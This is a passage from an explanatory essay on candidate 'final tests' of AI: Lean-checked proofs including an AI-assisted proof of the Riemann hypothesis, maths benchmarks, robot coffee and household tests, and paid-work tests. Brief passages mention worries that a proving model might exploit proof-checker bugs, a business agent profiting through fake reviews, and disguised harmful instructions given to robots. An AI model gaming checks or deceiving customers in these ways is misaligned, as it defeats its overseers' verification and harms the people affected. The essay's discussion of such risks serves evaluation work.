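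Nine of the ten problems have been solved, so this format is already close to saturation. The organisers plan another round for January 2027 and could accept longer proofs, as they have each time so far. Longer proofs would require more time from referees and contributors who are willing to keep a substantial result secret.

### How a computer marks a proof

A proof checker removes the need for referees to follow the argument. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, a programming language in which people or AI models write out every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. Mathlib, a shared library, supplies thousands of standard definitions and theorems, so nobody has to write them out again for each proof.

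Lean checks the proof but not whether the theorem is the one people wanted. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives 0 for 3 − 5, because the natural numbers don't include −2. A careless translation of a problem into Lean can therefore be much easier than the original, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, experts still have to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This usually means reading a few lines rather than the whole proof.

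The kernel can have bugs too. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding them during 2026. Some people worried that a model told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug if that were easier. Breitner had not seen any model do this without being asked, but the developers wanted better protection. He wrote a checker called con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and finished it shortly before people needed it for the Riemann hypothesis.

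### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly ½. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and the position of its zeros limits how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For instance, there are about 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is wrong by no more than about 150 million. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof.

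In August 2026 Anthropic published a paper about the zeta function, with Claude named as its author. Anthropic says Claude found the new result while trying, and failing, to settle the Riemann hypothesis. An OpenAI model then proved that the function has no zeros with a real part above ⅞. Before that, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

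On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a four-page note on Alpöge's website with no accompanying paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Alpöge had also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

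Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months of repeated expert guidance, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

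The checking took about a day. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers who maintain the software certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
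4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it, including con-leche and another checker with a proof of its own reliability.

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit it.

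On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's conventional, human-written 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. A year earlier, the shorter, human proof would have seemed by far the more credible of the two.

### A season of solved problems

Other famous problems were solved that autumn. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The conjecture implies that for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, doing even slightly better than the best known approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly.

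In November OpenAI released two more results. One, which Maier reported in a later newsletter, showed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that if two very large square tables of numbers are made twice as wide, multiplying them takes about 4.8 times as much work. With the method taught in school it takes 8 times as much, and many researchers had expected the best possible figure to be 4. The other result, which the mathematician Gil Kalai discussed on his blog, refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat sides.

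If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been the agreed final test, AI would now have passed it. Yet Epoch AI found in the same month that leading models still fell short of its employees' standard on ordinary research tasks. So solving even the most famous problem in mathematics does not show that an AI has every capability that matters.

### What a solved problem can and cannot show

People hear about the problems that AI solves and rarely about the ones it fails to solve. OpenAI's October release is unusually helpful because it included the number of problems tried, about 4,000. Leech and colleagues found results in it on 372 open problems, with full solutions for 63% and special cases for another 27%. OpenAI therefore fully solved around 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried.

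That is still an astonishing number. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to a single AI agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. But the 6% figure is a better guide to how the model would do on a new problem than any single success. It has no human equivalent, because a problem leaves the list of open problems as soon as a mathematician solves it, so mathematicians score zero by definition.

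Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Volunteers could use a proof checker to certify Alpöge's proof without understanding it, but no program can verify a new explanation for the fall of the Roman Empire. Biologists can test a prediction, but an experiment may take months and still leave room for argument. Developers can also use proof checkers during training to reward a model automatically whenever it finds a valid proof. Models may therefore improve faster in mathematics than in subjects where only people can judge the work, and success in mathematics would then overstate their ability elsewhere.

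Even within mathematics, translating problems into formal statements can become a bottleneck. The Riemann hypothesis has a vetted statement in Mathlib, but most research problems do not. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for about 156 of the October results (42%). For each proof, someone who knows the subject has to compare the formal statement with the original question.

Nobody knows how hard an open problem is before it is solved. A conjecture may have stayed open for fifty years because it is deep, or because only a few people have worked on it. Experts' ratings are of limited help, since mathematicians differ widely in taste. Bloom, who is on the editorial board of FrontierMath: Open Problems, says in comments published by Epoch AI that every mathematician will probably wonder why some of the problems are there.

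The benchmark's first solved problem shows how judgements of a problem's importance can change. The mathematician Will Brian had published it with Paul Larson in 2019, and they could not solve it then or in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports Brian's view that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal. A few months later, Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. That decision may well be right, but if organisers reconsider a problem's importance after AI has solved it, they can easily end up with a list on which AI never seems to make progress.

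It is also hard to divide credit between humans and AI. Epoch AI at first counted a solution as human unless the AI had worked entirely alone. A team then solved another of its problems, about a symmetrical structure called the Mathieu group M23, and one member said it would probably be impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI recorded the solution as human. In September 2026 it added a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and suggested counting these as AI solutions whenever someone needs a yes-or-no answer. The same work can therefore raise an AI's score or leave it unchanged, depending on the policy in force.

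The rush for results also affects people's work. Quanta Magazine reported in *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own amid rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. First Proof avoids most disputes over credit by running the systems itself, but it can do so only because its problems are small enough to finish in a day, so it could not accommodate a collaboration like Alpöge's, which lasted months.

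### Solving as a proxy for understanding

On 11 September 2026, before most of these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against using famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, says the declaration grew out of a week of discussion among the original signatories, who thought the matter too urgent for a longer consultation. A week after publication, it had more than 7,000 signatures.

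The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving is a tool, and a proxy, for the real aim of conceptual understanding. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest account of their reasoning among news reports. Famous problems are useful landmarks because, in the past, anyone who solved one had to discover new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they could teach them to students. The medallists fear that if companies mass-produce verdicts of "true" or "false", they may destroy the conditions in which new ideas grow. They also complain that companies have announced results hastily and without properly crediting earlier work, and they argue that students learn to do research by struggling with problems themselves.

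This is Goodhart's law applied to mathematics. For a century, the number of hard problems solved was a good measure of how much mathematicians understood, because they could not solve such problems without understanding them. Alpöge's 17 million lines mean that the number no longer reliably measures understanding, at least for now.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed many times. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages from decades of work, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. A whole community may have to interpret an AI's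 proof in the same way. Nguyen's employer competes to solve such problems, though that doesn't make the comparison wrong.

The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because somebody understood each part of the classification of finite simple groups as they wrote it, while nobody had understood most of Alpöge's proof when the checkers accepted it. People can come to understand a proof quickly, though. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through OpenAI's earlier result on the zeta function by 19 October, less than two weeks after its release. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne explain the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops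 on major AI results.

Knowing only whether a conjecture is true also has some value. Mathematicians had proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without that assumption. The medallists are most convincing about problems that serve mainly as landmarks, where few other results depend on the answer.

Their argument suggests that a test of AI should mark the explanation as well as the proof. First Proof does this in a modest way. In October its referees scored exposition and attribution separately, and found only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions adequately cited. Even ProofCouncil, which solved nine problems, received negative average marks for exposition on a third of its answers. A more ambitious test could give an AI's explanation to graduate students and see whether they can use its ideas to prove something else.

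### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

All these tests begin with a question that a person has already asked. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced that project's first round, acknowledges that it covers only the last and best-defined stage of research. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for measuring how well AI does it.

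A small example shows that a model may be able to prove a result it would not have proposed. *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) credits GPT-6 Astra with a key part of one proof. The author had needed a known lower bound to think of the theorem. When asked for lower bounds of that kind, the model did not come up with this one, but it could prove the bound once it was given the statement.

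Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested a more demanding test, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is a good choice because most of the ingredients already existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and noticed in 1907 that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. Mathematicians had developed the tools for describing curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Nobody yet had the idea that matter curves space and time, or the equations for it.

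Today's models were trained on many explanations of general relativity, so a derivation from one of them is little evidence that it can make discoveries. A model trained only on text up to 1911 would have to invent the theory's central concept. That would distinguish discovery from memory far better than an ordinary exam can, and unlike an open problem, the task is known to have a solution.

The organisers would have to train the model from scratch, since no one can reliably remove knowledge of physics from an existing model. They would need to exclude later editions of old books, modern introductions and library notes, any of which might mention Einstein's later work. The final stages of training could also introduce modern physics, because developers usually teach a model to follow instructions with examples written by living people or by other models.

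The question would need equally careful wording. "Find a theory of gravity in which mass curves spacetime" gives away most of the answer, while "Improve physics" is too vague. Even a request to make gravity consistent with special relativity gives a valuable hint, because choosing that problem was part of Einstein's achievement. The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on it in the summer of 1915 and reached essentially the same equations that November. The organisers could begin with a vague request, add hints one at a time, and report how many the model needed.

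Marking would be fairly easy. Physicists could check whether the model's equations are equivalent to Einstein's, give the extra 43 arcseconds for Mercury, and predict that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds. In 1911 Einstein published a figure for this bending that was about half as large. A model might also arrive at a theory like the one Gunnar Nordström proposed a year or two later, which fitted special relativity but gave the wrong figure for Mercury. That would be respectable physics, and the organisers should decide beforehand how much credit it earns.

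Attempts so far to build models with a historical cut-off show how scarce old training text is. Ranke-4B, from a group that includes the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth at the University of Zurich, is a family of small models trained from scratch on old texts. The training text for one version ends in 1913. Its developers used about 80 billion tokens, while Meta used some 15 trillion, nearly 190 times as many, for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Ranke-4B is meant for historians studying how people of a period thought, and it shows that a cut-off is feasible. But a model that small is far too weak for its failure in physics to mean much.

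Passing would therefore be much better evidence than failing, as with Turing's imitation game. Developers might make up for the shortage of text with artificial exercises in logic and mathematics, provided these don't introduce later ideas. They might also use far more computation on each page than modern training does.

A pass would still need careful interpretation, because everyone who builds the model knows the answer. A team could train twenty versions, adjusting its methods each time, and announce only the one that succeeded. Testing the same 1911 model on other discoveries of the next two decades, such as quantum mechanics and continental drift, would make a single coached success count for less. Somebody outside the team should choose those discoveries only after training is finished.

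## Can physical tasks be the final test?

A system that rediscovered general relativity might still fail to make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) recounts that Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted in 2007 that robots would "never" be able to make a cup of coffee. By 2009 AI researchers had turned his remark into a test. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* calls it the Wozniak Test, though it is now better known as the coffee test, and says a machine passes by making coffee in any randomly chosen home. *Robo habilis* treats the test as a special case of Nilsson's employment test.

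### What making coffee involves

Wozniak's own account of the task, quoted on the personal website Charcoal Design, is mostly about getting to the coffee machine. The robot has to reach the house, open the door, go the wrong way, turn back, find the kitchen and spot something that might be a coffee machine. Wozniak said people need 20 years to learn all this. The website objects that he confuses learning with problem-solving, since any visitor can find a kitchen in seconds. The objection is fair, but visitors are quick because they have been in many other houses. The test checks whether a machine has comparable experience and can apply it somewhere new.

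Inside the kitchen, the filters could be in any of a dozen cupboards, and the owner may keep an appliance out of sight. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies*, for example, describes a rice cooker on a high shelf.

The robot then has to handle what it finds. It must take down a mug, open a bag of coffee without tearing it, pour water and stop in time. Google measures one small part of this, identifying the right moment for an action, such as when to stop pouring coffee. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports an accuracy of 91.3% for the model and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a kettle pours 50 millilitres a second, stopping a second late could make a nearly full mug overflow.

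The robot also has to notice when something goes wrong and recover. If it spills the ground coffee, it should clean up and start again. If there are no filters, it has to find a substitute or another way to make coffee.

The robot must also do all this safely, near boiling water, other people's belongings and perhaps a small child. Whoever runs the test should decide beforehand whether a robot passes if it makes good coffee but scorches the worktop. Google DeepMind has published a test of another part of safety, in which people disguise harmful instructions to a robot as normal requests, though a robot that refuses them all can still cause accidents. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), in Chinese, reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attacks and an earlier robotics model 82%.

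### Why chores looked like a late milestone

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

The usual explanation is evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills have become efficient and feel effortless, while algebra is too recent for evolution to have helped much. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky added that people are least aware of what their minds do best, which makes those skills hard to describe to a programmer. Language models have a similar difficulty because they learned mostly from text, and people have written much more about algebra than about how hard to squeeze a wet mug.

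If Moravec was right, machines would be able to do chores that a ten-year-old finds easy only after they had mastered many things that take people years of study. So the coffee test looked like a good candidate for one of the last tests.

But the pattern Moravec described was not guaranteed to last, and some of it has already gone. In August 2026 two humanoid robots beat Usain Bolt's world record for the 100 metres, the faster one in 9.39 seconds, and then crashed into a padded wall (Scientific American, *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*). General-purpose language models have also become surprisingly good at controlling robots. They take the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

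### Holson's humanoid olympics

The roboticist Benjie Holson was disappointed by an earlier edition of the games at which those robots ran. In September 2025 he published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which proposed bronze, silver and gold medals for chores instead, such as opening doors, putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. He warned against reading too much into popular videos of robots folding laundry, because basic folding happens to suit current techniques and many other chores do not.

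Holson expected robots to win some bronze medals within a month or two, and thought the hardest tasks might take up to a year and a half. Robots completed almost all of the tasks in the first three months, according to Briefly's *Why humanoid robots are learning everyday tasks faster than expected*. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that the key and peanut butter tasks would require a sense of force, but the company Physical Intelligence managed both using only vision.

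Holson also explains that a person operates the robot by remote control through the same task hundreds of times, and the developers train a model on the recordings. A reader of Holson's blog objected that, with enough good demonstrations, a model can overfit to most tasks. The olympics therefore mainly tested whether people could teach a robot a chore they had known about in advance. The robots did much better than an expert had predicted, but Wozniak's robot would have to work in a kitchen where nobody had given it a demonstration.

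### Household tasks in simulation

Researchers can vary the surroundings much more cheaply in a simulation. Stanford University's BEHAVIOR Challenge uses simulated homes and full-length chores, from making toast to tidying a room, as Myers describes in *behavior challenge charts the way forward for domestic robotics*. Stanford's *2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2025) supplied 10,000 demonstrations for 50 tasks, totaling more than 1,200 hours, or about seven minutes per demonstration.

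The main measure is the Q-score, the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the robot achieves. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* argues that this partial credit makes it easier to compare systems than a simple pass or fail. It also makes the systems look better. A leading entry in 2025 had a Q-score of about 25%, but the best rate of fully completed tasks on the private test was 12.4%, according to Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results. People who want a robot to finish a household chore will care more about the completion rate.

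Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, written by the winners, explains some of the difficulty. All the demonstrations were successful, so the models had no examples of recovering from a mistake. Many stages of a task also look alike. A robot in front of a closed fridge may be about to take out the milk or may have just put it back, and it can't tell which without some memory of what it has done.

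That result predates the models that now lead in robot control. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) doubled the number of tasks to 100 and used seven homes, four of them new. Its rules also include time limits and hidden versions of the tasks, which decide the final ranking.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a newer test, published on 25 November. A language model writes and runs code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes, from which it may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. Task details, such as the melody to play or the height of the shelf, also change.

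| Model | Full successes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

The results vary widely from task to task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts across all models. On the other four tasks, Astra must have succeeded about half the time.

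Those four include part of the coffee test. The robot has to pour at least 150 millilitres of water from a kettle through a coffee dripper and spill no more than 5%. It doesn't have to find the kitchen, search the cupboards or figure out how to use somebody else's machine.

### Results on real robots

A simulator only approximates how cloth folds and water splashes, so a task can be harder or easier there than in a real room. XDOF, a robotics company, runs a test called Ember-0 on real two-armed robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), in Chinese, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials across 16 tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid trials, and tied a knot in a rope. The same model had failed completely with laundry in the simulation, though the robots and tasks were different.

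Harder tasks are still slow and expensive. Playground found that, on the real robots of another benchmark, RoboDojo-RC, the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115, mostly because of failed attempts. A single attempt took about three minutes and cost about $12.

Playground also calculates that the best model will complete about nine in ten of these tasks within a year if progress continues at the pace since September, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The higher estimate projects a year ahead from only three months of progress, and Playground offers robot evaluations as a service. Still, XDOF also expects models to saturate its own test soon, so physical benchmarks may not last much longer than written ones.

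### A known production line and an unknown kitchen

The most impressive success rate, 96%, comes from a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany (Parada, 2026). A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced on 10 November, turned camera images and instructions into movements of the robot's arms and hands, while a second model kept track of the overall job.

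The robot had to see and grasp each bracket, because parts in a bin lie at all angles. But it had information about what the parts were, where the bins stood and what to do next. It would not have this kind of information in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Factory work instead requires reliability and speed. A failure rate of one in 25 is excellent for a demonstration but may be too high to be useful on a line that makes hundreds of cars a day. According to 凤凰网科技, Google did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving. If there were only 100 trials, the true success rate could be from about 90% to 98%.

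The same model is less reliable at household tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), also in Chinese, reports that the model closes a toolbox lid 93% of the time, takes down a hanging mug and puts it on a table 75% of the time, and sweeps rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. Its predecessor scored 0%, 29% and 0%.

These rates matter more when a chore has many steps. Suppose making coffee takes ten steps, each as difficult as the mug. With a 75% success rate on each step, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If the robot notices every failure and can try each step once more, the chance rises to about 52%. Recovering from mistakes would help more than raising the success rate on each step to 90%, which would give about 35%. But retrying works only for mistakes the robot can undo, which excludes breaking the mug.

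Neither test can replace the other. A robot that made coffee in 70% of strangers' homes would be a remarkable achievement, but a 30% failure rate would be too high for a factory. A robot that sorted brackets perfectly for a year might still be unable to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Telling the body from the mind

Physical tests are hard to interpret as tests of AI because they measure the model, the robot's body and the connection between them all at once. A robot that spills water may have planned badly, or it may have a weak grip, a blurred camera or a slow connection, and it gets the same score in each case.

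The way a model is connected to a robot can by itself make a large difference to the result. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded at selecting objects 90% of the time when it directed the movements from what it saw, but only 25% of the time on an easier version of the task when it had to choose from a menu of preset motions. Anthropic also found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an existing controller that handles the movement.

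Hands matter too, though perhaps less than one might expect. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an earlier Google model with a five-fingered hand unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. The hand could hold and turn a bulb, so the difficulty was probably in lining it up with the socket. The model may have controlled the hand poorly, or the hand may have had too little touch sensing to guide the bulb in. A capable model can do a lot even with a poor body. Williams's (2026) *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five attempts it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

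Testers can check whether a failure was due to the robot's body or the model by letting a person operate the same robot. If the person succeeds, the body was good enough. BEHAVIOR has something close to this control, since people produced its demonstrations by operating the simulated robot remotely. The low scores in 2025 were therefore mostly due to the models. An article from the Queensland Brain Institute similarly argued that real robots were already agile enough for housework but were bad at making sense of the world.

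The opposite control gives the model a human body, so that poor dexterity can't explain its mistakes. In *can claude teach me to make coffee*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a person followed instructions from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The model made three mistakes that it could not recover from without help, in a task that the post estimates would take an experienced person seven minutes. If such mistakes occur at random at that rate, the chance of making coffee without one is about 5%. This was a single trial of a model that is now old, and the post calls its own estimate very noisy.

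Speed is harder to assign to either side. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay by the MIT researcher Phillip Isola, notes that language models pause between commands, partly because they think slowly and partly because of the internet connection. A person who reacted that slowly to an overflowing cup would seem incompetent, but an engineer might reduce the robot's delay by running the model on a computer inside it.

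### How well physical tests meet the criteria

Physical work is a large part of what people can do, and written exams don't test it. An unfamiliar home is also much harder to memorise than a list of questions. A robot trained in a thousand other kitchens has an advantage in the next one, but so does a person with that experience, and most people would call the advantage skill.

The table applies the seven criteria for a final test to a coffee test in strangers' homes and to Artificial Analysis's simulation.

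| Criterion | Coffee test in real homes | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Room at the top | Little, unless speed and spills count | None above 100 |
| Reliable marking | Good, apart from judgements about safety | Very good, since software measures the result |
| Breadth | One chore that uses many abilities | Ten tasks, all physical |
| Resistance to contamination | Good, if the home really is new | Fairly good, since the scenes change but the kinds of task do not |
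| Human comparison | Easy, since most adults could take the test | Harder, since a person would have to operate the robot |
| Cost | High | Much lower |
| Clarity about a pass | Fairly clear for coffee, unclear for anything else | Unclear for real homes |

The coffee test is easy to exploit because it covers only one task. A developer who knows the task in advance can train a robot on every popular coffee machine, and that robot might be useless at changing a bed. The organisers could prevent this by choosing both the chore and the home on the day. Developers already seem to train models specifically for robotics. Playground found that models that are better at coding usually control robots better, but that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots much better than expected from their coding scores. It says their developers probably tuned them for robotics.

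The time needed for testing is a harder problem to solve. XDOF can run 480 trials in a day because six identical robots repeat the same tasks side by side. Visiting 100 homes for an hour each would take two and a half working weeks before travel, and no two trials would be the same. If a robot succeeded in all 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To compare a second robot fairly, testers would have to either use the same homes with everything back in its original place or visit enough different ones for the easy and hard kitchens to average out.

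Passing the coffee test would be strong evidence that a robot can find its way around and use its hands in ordinary homes, but failing it would be much weaker evidence about the model's intelligence. For much of his career the physicist Stephen Hawking could not have made coffee in any kitchen, and nobody took this as evidence about his mind. An AI without a body could likewise transform mathematics, software or drug design, with people or simpler machines doing the physical work.

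## Can long projects and paid work be the final test?

Much paid work requires no physical ability beyond using a keyboard and a telephone. One reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter commented that HLE was just a standard exam with hard questions, and that the real last exam would be to do what some people can do. The reader's examples were teaching a course and continually improving the teaching based on its results and new research, building a software product over a long period while a supervisor gradually supplied the requirements, and learning to persuade people, in one-to-one phone calls, to vote for a particular candidate.

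AI has come closest to passing the third. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In the reader's version, though, the AI would ask for votes instead of donations and would have to learn the skill on the job. That version would be hard to run ethically, because an AI that passed it during a real election would have changed the result.

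Teaching is much further from a clear result. A course may run only twice a year, so an AI that changed one thing each time would need years to show that its changes helped, and differences between classes would make the results harder to compare. Researchers have tested whether models learn from experience in faster settings. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a July test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and showed little sign of learning from experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses linked professional assignments in which lessons from the early ones should help with the later ones. An AI might be a better teacher than most people from the first day, but it would also have to improve to pass the reader's test.

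### Every job that people are paid for

Nils Nilsson's employment test covers all three examples and everything else that people do for a living. He proposed it in 2005, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, as a replacement for the Turing test. Until machines can do every job, the test measures their progress by the fraction they can do acceptably. Nilsson argued for general systems that could learn or be taught a job, as a new employee would, rather than a separate program for each job.

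The full test would take so much work that nobody has run it. The American government lists 867 occupations, and trying a machine for one month in each of ten workplaces per occupation would take, by a rough calculation, more than 700 years of work, all of it in places where mistakes cost money. Some jobs would also be hard to score on any budget. A congregation may refuse a machine as its priest however well the machine preaches, and we could learn little about the machine's abilities from that refusal.

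The fraction also depends on whether the tester counts occupations or workers. Cashiers and clockmakers are one occupation each, but there are many more cashiers. A machine that could do only the ten most common jobs would score about 1% if every occupation counted equally, and far more if every worker did.

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in 2023 in which an AI would receive $100,000 and have to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The result would depend on what customers bought. The AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the advertising. People would approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign the papers.

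This test is attractive because it needs no answer key or panel of experts, and last year's winning product is little help this year. But profit is a noisy measure of skill. A gambler who starts with $100,000, makes only fair bets, and stops at either zero or $1 million has a one in ten chance of reaching the million. If 50 developers each entered an agent that only gambled like this, the chance of at least one pass would be over 99%. Suleyman's rules exclude casinos, but spending the whole stake on one fashionable gadget is a fairly similar gamble. The organisers could deal with this by counting every attempt and requiring repeated passes, since a pure gambler would have only a one in a thousand chance of passing three times in a row.

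Harm is harder to deal with. An agent can make its million with fake reviews, or by selling goods that break after the refund period, and the bank balance looks the same. Somebody would have to go through the agent's messages and accounts and judge what was acceptable, so the test would again need expert markers.

Competition would also affect the result. One agent that finds a cheap supplier of garden lamps may make a good profit, but if ten thousand copies of it find the same supplier in the same week, most will lose money, even though each is as capable as the first. Failure in a market full of AI agents would therefore be weaker evidence of low ability than failure in 2023.

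Researchers can repeat a controlled version more easily. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has AI agents run a business, and it criticises other long tests, including one in which agents learn from a single environment for 12 to 72 hours, for stopping as soon as the agent reaches its goal. Running a shop has no such endpoint, so an agent that orders too much stock in March still has to pay for it in May, and it can do better the next year only if it remembers why it ordered so much.

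### How METR converts success into hours

The reader's software project has the most evidence behind it, thanks to METR, which asks how long the tasks are that a model can finish. It introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

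1. Collect software tasks of very different lengths, from quick ones to ones that take a skilled person many hours.
2. Have people with the relevant expertise do the tasks, and record how long they take.
3. Run the model on every task, about eight times each.
4. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

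With invented figures for one model, the results might look like this.

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's success rate | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 4 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1 |
| 16 hours | 20% | ¼ |

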